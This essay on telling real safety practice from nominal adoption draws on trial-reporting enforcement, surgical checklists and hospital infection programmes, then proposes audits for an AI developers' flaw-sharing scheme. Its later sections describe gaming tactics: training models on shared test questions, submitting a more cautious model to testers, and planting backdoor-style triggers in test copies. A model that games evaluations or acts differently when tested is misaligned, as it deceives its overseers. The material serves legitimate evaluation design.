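A 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The sponsor is the organisation or person in charge of a trial, such as a drug company or a university. The law was unclear about which trials it covered until the government issued a detailed rule, which took effect in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, so a trial a year overdue could in theory cost its sponsor over $3.6 million.

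In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41%) on time and 964 late, and the remaining 1,523 had no results in the registry. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

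Companies reported results on time more often than universities and hospitals did. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for other non-government sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. The odds were also about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large sponsors can employ people to file results, while a small one may depend on a doctor who has since moved to another hospital. Much of the missing data may therefore reflect neglect rather than a wish to hide unfavourable results.

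Trial results missing from a registry may have been reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. 46% had results in a registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years, including in journals and conference abstracts. The registry still matters because papers may leave out planned outcomes and patients may need the results sooner.

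DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no fines and no public record of enforcement under the new rule. The FDA told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. They concluded that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines and other penalties.

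Voluntary standards have not clearly worked better. In 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) called for all trials to make their methods and results public. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed this but argued that achieving it would require audits and individual accountability. Five years later, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) found 1,468 overdue trials with no results on the US registry, only four of which it counted as covered by the US law. Only 1.6% of the universities' trials met the WHO's standard for best practice. Some of the others may have reported their results elsewhere, so this figure reflects only reporting on this registry.

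### Enforcement up to late 2026

In February 2020, a federal court extended the duty to report to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. But the FDA did not issue its first public notice of noncompliance until 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*. The agency normally sends a preliminary warning, called a pre-notice, first. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 but, by spring 2026, had escalated only eight to formal notices and had not fined anyone.

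On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the registry's quality control. The campaign group TranspariMED says the FDA had probably never contacted most of the institutions before about their duty to report results.

Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) notes that the reminders were not formal enforcement and reports the FDA's estimate that sponsors had not submitted results for 29.6% of eligible trials. DeVito and colleagues put the figure at 36% in 2019. Reporting may have improved, but the two counts probably cover different sets of trials, because the FDA can see confidential information about which trials the law covers and the court ruling added older trials.

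DeVito now seems more hopeful about gentle methods. In The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, he says that just notifying sponsors might "scare enough people into reporting". He may be right if most results go unreported through neglect, but reminders are less likely to work on a company with a commercial reason to withhold a bad result.

The FDA has since gone further, sending noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Recipients have 30 days to act before the agency can take further steps. Two letters are very few compared with 3,000 trials, but every other sponsor can read about them.

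The FDA could test whether its reminders worked by publishing how many of the 3,000 trials had reported results six months later. As of November 2026, it did not publicly track compliance, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. The website names the sponsor of each overdue trial and calculates the fines that the government could have imposed. It can do this because the registry is public and every trial has a due date. Outsiders could not build a similar website for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which is private.

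### The surgical checklist

Trial registries are meant to change what researchers report. The WHO instead designed its 19-item checklist for operating theatres to change patient care directly and reduce serious complications of surgery. Staff go through it together to prevent mistakes such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving an instrument inside a patient.

*Surgical checklists* (2013) cites early results in which deaths after major surgery fell by 47% and complications by 36%, with an even larger fall in deaths after emergency operations. If a checklist could really nearly halve surgical deaths, it would be among the cheapest improvements in medicine.

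Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, which allowed Urbach and colleagues to study it on a much larger scale. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) reports that they studied 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after. The hospitals reported high compliance, but Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths.

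With samples this large, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the early one. If 1% of patients had died before the change, a 47% reduction would lower the rate to 0.53%, a difference of 0.47 percentage points, with a standard error of only about 0.04 points. A 5% reduction would be a difference of 0.05 points, which the study could easily have missed. The Ontario result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, which would still save lives across a whole province.

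Defenders of the checklist can reply that Ontario tested an order to use it rather than the checklist itself. The hospitals reported their own compliance, and a nurse can tick all 19 boxes while the surgeon is washing her hands, leaving the same record as if the whole team had stopped to talk. Hospitals that volunteer to try something new are also likely to take it more seriously than those that have to. This explanation is plausible, but observations from operating theatres would make it more convincing. If it is right, a government cannot get the early results simply by requiring the form.

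Hospitals in Ontario may also have had less to gain if their staff were already doing most of the steps on the checklist. Comparing deaths before and after a change can mislead in either direction. If surgery was becoming safer anyway, the early studies overstated the checklist's effect. The Ontario study could have missed a real benefit if patients there became older or sicker between the two periods in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

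Other studies are similarly mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2016) reviewed 25 of them. In one British study of 965 orthopaedic operations, deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but both changes could easily have been due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

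An American study of a surgical checklist, covering 6,935 operations, shows why it matters which outcome researchers put first. Deaths and the overall rate of surgical wound infections barely changed. But Tillman and colleagues also reported infections separately for seven kinds of surgery, and in colorectal surgery the rate fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. The checklist may have helped these patients most, since they had by far the highest rate to begin with. However, with seven independent comparisons, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Someone promoting the checklist could truthfully report that infections halved among colorectal patients and leave out the overall results.

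### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care units often give patients drugs through a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause a dangerous infection. In Michigan, more than 100 units joined the Keystone programme, which promoted a checklist of five precautions. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient with full sterile drapes, choose a vein under the collarbone if possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needed.

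The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. England's health service tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with the *Matching Michigan* programme, which almost every adult intensive care unit in the country joined. By the end, the English rate was 1.48. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) reports a 60% reduction.

Infections fell in the English units that took part in the programme, but *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes evidence that the programme did not cause the fall. The units joined in four groups, one after another, so the evaluators could also see what happened in units that were still waiting. The first group started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. If the programme had caused the fall, the later groups should have stayed near that rate until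 they joined. Instead, each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after taking part.

Infection rates were falling just as fast in the waiting units as in those already taking part. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling just as fast too. Researchers call such a widespread change a secular trend. The same thing happened in the chemical industry, where companies outside Responsible Care also cut their emissions sharply.

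Dixon-Woods and colleagues see no serious doubt that precautions such as washing hands and using sterile drapes work. The waiting units already knew about them, because the English health department had been promoting nearly the same instructions since 2007. The staged introduction therefore tested whether joining the programme added anything to what units were already doing, and apparently it added little. There was also little room for improvement, since in any given month almost two-thirds of the units reported no infections.

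The Michigan results look more reliable, though the original evaluation had no comparison group. Another study compared 95 of the hospitals with 364 others in the region and found that deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall more. A trial elsewhere randomly assigned hospitals to the programme, and those that used it reduced infections faster than the general trend. A programme can probably do more where the practices are new and infections are common.

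The English organisers had copied most of the material but not the way people worked together, according to Dixon-Woods and colleagues.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| The precautions | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls at first, then workshops every six months | Two training events for each group; few people joined later calls |
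| Who counted infections | Infection control staff independent of the unit, at the organisers' request | Each unit decided for itself |

### What happened on the wards

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff in 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 people. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five, it had strengthened existing efforts. In the other 11, staff credited it with little except getting them to set up a system to count infections.

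The checklist was meant to prompt doctors while they inserted a line. Only eight of the 17 units understood this, and only two consistently used it that way. Others used it to check the work afterwards, which can help with audits but is too late to remind a doctor to use the drapes. An auditor who looked only at completed checklists would have had trouble telling which units had used them as prompts.

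Most staff took the main precautions, including in the two units outside the programme, but senior doctors could overrule them. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because a particular senior doctor did it that way and would not let anyone do otherwise. The junior doctor knew the right procedure, so another training session would not have helped.

The parts of the programme that were meant to change such habits had the least effect. Each unit was supposed to form a safety team of nurses, doctors and senior managers, but one team met only by email, and many mainly produced the infection figures. Only three of the 17 units handed out the survey meant to start a discussion about safety. Some managers made matters worse by sending emails that demanded missing data, and a nurse said her colleagues had gone back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors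 inserted lines.

Collecting data did not always lead to action, either. Some units that found a high infection rate blamed poor data and changed nothing. Others took a low rate as proof they had no problem, although their counting was not always good enough to show this. Many doctors and nurses thought they had dealt with these infections years before, and someone in one unit changed the title on the programme's file from "Matching Michigan" to "Exceeding Michigan".

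The differences in counting also make the national figures less certain. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, and some of the apparent improvement could have come from changes in how staff looked for them. England set up a collaboration in 2011 to create a standard national surveillance system, partly because units varied so much in how they detected and reported infections.

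The transformed unit discovered that its infection rate was much higher than anyone had thought. Its staff believed the figures, and a young senior doctor persuaded his colleagues to follow the same rules as their juniors. When a doctor inserted a line, a senior nurse checked each step and was expected to interrupt if something went wrong. At first, the unit chose its most confident nurses to do this, and they observed the senior doctors too. The infection rate fell to zero.

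This is only one unit, and infections were falling across the country, so it might have improved without the programme, though its staff said that earlier attempts to change their habits had largely failed. The researchers also grouped the units by how much credit staff gave the programme, not by a formal measure of how well they followed it, and people can be wrong about why they changed. Julian Bion, who co-wrote the study, had helped lead the programme and might have judged it more kindly as a result, but the findings are hardly flattering.

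This unit's checklists were better evidence than most because each tick meant that a nurse had watched the step and been free to object. In a unit where the doctor filled in the form afterwards, a tick reflected only what the doctor remembered or wanted others to believe.

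## How to tell better practice from nominal adoption

Hospital staff who filled in the catheter checklist after the procedure were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, and the same is true of an AI developer that joins a testing scheme without changing how it works. Sociologists have studied the gap between formally adopting a practice and following it since the 1970s. Their explanations help in choosing measures that a company can't satisfy just by appearing to comply.

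### Why organisations adopt forms without substance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes on paper, from its daily work. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, rather than to coordinate work, as was usually thought. On this view, a company with a safety department looks responsible to courts, investors and the public whether or not the department makes anything safer.

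But general rules often fit particular jobs badly. Enforcing every rule would get in the way of the work, and close inspection would create a public record of the organisation's failures. Organisations therefore let their formal structure diverge from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave decisions to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting awkward data. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and inspection becomes a formality.

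Decoupling should be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect, with schooling, which is harder to inspect. AI safety testing is probably closer to schooling, because a customer soon notices that a chatbot is slow, but not that its developer tested it badly.

Meyer and Rowan's article is mostly theoretical, so it cannot show how often decoupling happens. Westphal and Zajac studied a case that is easier to measure in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US companies were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many adopted plans to buy back their own shares. Some bought the shares, while others left the plan largely symbolic. Investors can check whether a company has bought shares, so this promise is much easier to verify than the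 vague ones in AI safety frameworks.

Gaps between policy and practice can arise unintentionally. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without central coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally. An evaluator who finds a gap at an AI developer should therefore ask how it arose before accusing anyone of bad faith.

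A company can also do everything it promised and achieve nothing. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this a gap between means and ends, and argues that it has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. For example, a developer might run a shared set of tests on every model, even though the tests cover only conversation and its customers mostly use the models as agents. The certified chemical companies whose emissions did not fall may have had the same problem.

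Bromley and Powell expect organisations that monitor activities with unclear benefits to develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals. A developer could end up with a large compliance team that updates its templates every year while the team that searches for flaws remains understaffed. Measures of activity would still show steady progress. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes the related argument that researchers studying corporate social responsibility need to shift from asking whether companies carry out activities to asking what those activities do for society and the environment.

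*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a similar problem in governments, called "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without learning to do the same work. Foreign donors helped the Solomon Islands build a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases continued to grow. The new buildings were therefore a poor measure of whether the justice system had improved.

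Pritchett and colleagues blame the people who reward such copying as well as those who do it. If donors pay for buildings and model laws, a ministry has little reason to try something less familiar that might work better. Donors can also add to the problem by giving a new organisation too much to do too soon. A small AI institute that had to assess every frontier model within a month might well produce reports that looked thorough but contained very little.

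Some things should be copied, though. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of a cheap, effective vaccine, which countries don't need to reinvent. In AI, a format for test logs or a patch for a known software flaw can be copied in much the same way. A process for deciding whether a bad result should stop a release is much harder to copy, because it depends on who has authority in the company and whether staff dare to use it.

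Regulators may not always want to know whether practice has improved or a change has been adopted only in name. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice are sincere about it. A minister who has just announced an agreement with developers may have little interest in a study that could show it changed nothing. It would therefore be safer to agree on the measures, and who publishes them, before the announcement.

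### Whether nominal adoption can be a first step

Symbolic commitments may still be worth having. A promise gives employees something to quote when a manager wants to skip a test. A company that needs a safety framework has to hire people who can write one, and they may then press the company to follow it. Even Meyer and Rowan think that people who publicly support a structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers' current safety frameworks may be more useful for improving internal risk management than for holding companies to account.

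The best evidence on when commitments lead to better practice comes from US factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether factories that had committed to self-regulation then complied better with the law. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

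The result about threats is harder to interpret than the result about surveillance. Threats might make managers resentful, or they might lead companies that never intended to change to join. In either case, Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their findings suggest that a voluntary AI scheme could lead to real change if somebody monitors its members, but would probably work worst for the developers that most need to improve.

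Researchers would need to follow the same companies for several years to show that nominal adoption was a first step toward better practice. Suppose ten developers sign up to run a shared test, and two are running it properly after six months, five after a year and eight after two years. This increase would support the idea, especially if developers that had not signed changed much less. If the number stayed at two while the companies published more about their commitment, signing would look more like a substitute for change.

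Changes in the wording of a company's promises are another clue. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weakened framework is a sensible revision or a retreat. A company might drop a test because a better one exists or because it kept failing the old one. Publishing a dated sentence of explanation with each revision would help readers tell which.

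*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to reconstruct the evidence later. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including on red-teaming and information sharing. Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

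These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company might have good security and sensibly choose not to disclose it. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had less time to act.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but this does not show that the Forum improved them. They are large companies with a lot to publish, and all six were among the first to sign. Four of the 30 indicators also concern information sharing, including whether a company has a forum for it, so membership itself may have added a few points to their scores.

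Nobody had set up a way to monitor the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment after a period such as six months, and say whether they did anything they would not have done without it. Companies may overstate how much the commitments changed what they did, so a scheme also needs measures that someone else can check.

### Measures for the five levels

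| Level of evidence | Measure | How a company could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joined | Signed commitments | Promise only to "consider" things | Require a named action and a deadline |
| 2. Used the shared material | Number of tests run | Run a few questions, or test an old model | Another laboratory reruns a random sample |
| 3. Used it as intended | Scores on the model due for release | Train the model on the shared questions | Compare scores on shared and held-out questions |
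| 4. Changed a decision or safeguard | Findings that led to changes; time to repair; releases altered | Take credit for changes already planned; make narrow repairs; announce a false delay | Dated records; retests with new variants; release plans filed in advance |
| 5. Reduced failures or harm | Successful attacks and incidents | Look less hard, or define incidents more narrowly | Fixed definitions, outside testers and a comparison group |

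Another laboratory can check a company's tests by rerunning only a sample of them. If the company ran one test in ten improperly, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of including at least one of the bad runs. The company must not know in advance which runs the laboratory will choose. Both sides should also agree on how large a difference matters, because scores in the AI institutes' first joint maths test differed by 6.5 points even though nobody cheated.

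Comparing a model's scores on shared and held-out questions can reveal whether it has memorised the shared ones. Rerunning the same questions will not, because the model will do just as well the second time. Suppose testers randomly divide 400 questions into two equal sets, and a developer's model scores 60% on each. They share one set. A year later, the developer's new model scores 85% on the shared questions and 68% on the held-out ones. The company could truthfully announce a gain of 25 points, but the gain on questions the model had not seen was only eight points.

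The remaining gap of 17 points has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap doesn't prove that the company cheated, because contamination can happen by accident. Developers could also game the held-out set by submitting a more cautious model than the one they sell, so the testers should later buy access as ordinary customers and repeat some of the questions.

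### Following a finding to a repair

The most direct evidence of the fourth level is a record of what a company did with one shared finding. For example, the record might show that Larkfield, the hypothetical company used earlier to explain the five levels, received a jailbreak on 3 March, which the scheme had numbered 117. Its engineers tried it on 4 March and found that it worked. They added the jailbreak to the tests they run on every new model and changed a filter on 12 March. On 20 March, the tester who found the jailbreak tried it again, along with ten new versions.

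The easiest way to game such a record is to take credit for work that was already under way. If Larkfield's engineers had already requested the filter change in February, finding 117 did not prompt it, though it may have sped it up. Engineers usually date such requests, so an auditor with access to the company's systems could check this quickly. The new versions of the jailbreak show whether the filter blocks more than the exact original wording.

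Time to repair is also useful, but an average can mislead. Suppose Larkfield receives reports of ten flaws, repairs six in five days each and has not repaired the other four after 90 days. It could truthfully report that its average repair took five days. The share of all reported flaws repaired within 30 days, here 60%, is a fairer measure. Companies should also start the clock when they receive a report, because starting it only after they confirm the flaw would leave out any delay in confirming it.

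Changes to release decisions are stronger evidence than most repairs because a delay costs money. But a company could fake a delay by announcing an early date it never expected to meet, then blaming safety concerns when it missed the date. To avoid this suspicion, it could file its planned date with the scheme before the tests begin, along with the results that would make it postpone or restrict the release. Researchers do something similar when they name a drug trial's main outcome in advance.

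To tell whether a company acts on its evaluations, outsiders need to know how often a result crossed the threshold the company had set and what the company did each time. The number of delayed releases means little by itself, because the company's models may have passed every test. If no result crossed the threshold, outsiders should ask whether it was set at a sensible level.

Incident counts can be even more misleading because, like the infection counts in English hospitals, they depend on how hard people look. A good scheme could raise a company's count for a year or two by improving its monitoring. Testers can avoid this problem by introducing a known number of flaws and measuring how many each company finds.

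### An invented example with planted flaws

A planted flaw is one that testers deliberately put into a copy of a model or a test environment. For example, they might train the copy to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase, or leave open an internet connection that should be closed. Real customers must not have access to the copy. Because the testers know how many flaws they planted, they can calculate what share of them a company finds. They should also count false alarms, or a company could get a perfect score by reporting everything as suspicious.

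All the figures in this example are invented. Five companies are about to join a sharing scheme, and five others are not. Testers ask each of the ten to look for 20 planted flaws, then repeat the exercise a year later with 20 new flaws of similar difficulty.

| Average number of flaws found | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Five non-members | 7 | 11 | +4 |

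The scheme's organisers could announce that members now find five more flaws than before. But non-members improved by four without joining, perhaps because everybody's tools got better. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the non-members' change from the members':

(13 − 8) − (11 − 7) = 1

The estimated benefit of membership is therefore one flaw out of 20. This assumes that members would have improved as much as non-members if they had not joined, which might be wrong in either direction. Companies that are keen to improve may be more likely to join and would have improved faster anyway, which would make the scheme look better than it is. If members publish what they learn, non-members may also improve because of the scheme, which would make it look worse than it is.

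Chance is a bigger problem with so few companies. Suppose the changes at individual companies have a standard deviation of 2 within each group, so that a typical company's change differs from its group's average by about two flaws. The standard error of the estimate is then

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.26

With ten companies, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors each way, which gives 1 plus or minus 2.9. The true effect could plausibly be anything from about two fewer flaws found to about four more, so we can't tell from the data whether the scheme had any effect.

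The members' gain of five flaws has a margin of error of only about 2.5 either way, so it would look convincing to anyone who did not check the non-members' results. The testers would need more than 60 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real benefit of one flaw, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that.

### Comparing flaws instead of companies

Comparing different flaws within the same companies can still be informative when a scheme has few members. In a second invented example, five companies face 40 types of flaw. A coordinator who works for none of them shares 20 randomly chosen types immediately and plans to share the other 20 six months later. Just before the second batch goes out, testers plant one flaw of each type at every company.

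Each half of the list gives 5 × 20, or 100, attempts at detection. The companies find 70% of the flaws whose types they have heard about and 50% of the others, a difference of 20 percentage points. Company-wide improvements should not affect this difference much, because a company that hires better testers or buys better software will probably find more of both. If the 200 attempts were independent, the standard error would be

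√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068

and the 95% interval would be 20 points plus or minus about 13. That would be fairly good evidence that sharing helped.

However, the attempts are not independent. Some types of flaw are harder to find than others, so if one company misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too. Five companies that miss the same obscure flaw provide much less information than five that miss different ones. Attempts by the same company are also related because they involve the same people and tools.

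Shared difficulty can greatly increase the margin of error. With five companies, it multiplies the margin by √(1 + 4*r*), where *r* is the correlation between two companies' results on the same type of flaw. An *r* of 0 means the results are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means all companies find or miss the same types. If *r* is 0.3, the margin rises from about 13 points to about 20, which is as large as the apparent benefit. If *r* is 1, it is about 30 points, because each half of the list contains only 20 separate results. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the share of companies that found each type and comparing the 20 shares from one half with the 20 from the other. They could reduce the margin by pairing types of similar difficulty before choosing at random which of each pair to share first.

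Sharing in two stages provides a second test. Once the companies have received the remaining 20 types, their detection of those flaws should rise from 50% towards 70%. If it stays at 50%, the first batch may just have been easier to detect. The *Matching Michigan* evaluation made a similar comparison using hospital units that were still waiting to join.

Two other problems are harder to remove. What a company learns from one type of flaw may help it find another, so the difference of 20 points would understate the benefit. The difference would overstate the benefit if the company concentrated on the types it had heard about and neglected the rest. Testing all 40 types before any sharing begins would help distinguish these cases. If detection of the unshared types had fallen from 60% to 50%, for example, the scheme would mostly have shifted effort from those types to the shared ones.

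The coordinator must not withhold dangerous flaws for the sake of this design. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that gets useful instructions for a biological weapon out of several companies' models. If half the companies had to wait six months to hear about it, attackers might find the same jailbreak in the meantime, and no improvement in the statistics would justify that risk. The coordinator should tell every affected developer about such a flaw immediately, and researchers can still record how long each one takes to repair it.

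The random draw should be limited to harmless flaws, such as planted ones that exist only in test copies or minor faults like a mistake in a grading program. Someone outside the study should decide which flaws qualify, because researchers who need more data may be tempted to call a flaw minor. If anyone finds a dangerous real example of a type of flaw whose sharing has been delayed, the coordinator should share that type immediately. Because the study leaves out the most serious flaws, it provides little direct evidence about how companies handle them, and companies may respond to those flaws faster or share less about them.

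### Data to collect from the first day

Most of these comparisons are impossible without records from before the sharing began. Companies are also more likely to agree to keep records before they know which ones will embarrass them. A sharing scheme should collect at least the following from its first day, even if it publishes only totals:

- what each member promised, when it joined, and the date and reason for every later change to the promise;
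- results on planted flaws from before the sharing starts, from non-members as well if they agree;
- a number for each shared finding, with the dates on which the sender found it, the scheme passed it on and each recipient tested it;
- for each test run, the versions of the test and the model, the settings, the share of questions used and a log that another laboratory can use for a rerun;
- separate scores on shared and held-out questions;
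- the dates on which members received, repaired and retested each flaw, including the flaws they have not repaired;
- planned release dates, the results that would change them, and what the company decided;
- the number of findings that members chose not to share, with a general reason for each.
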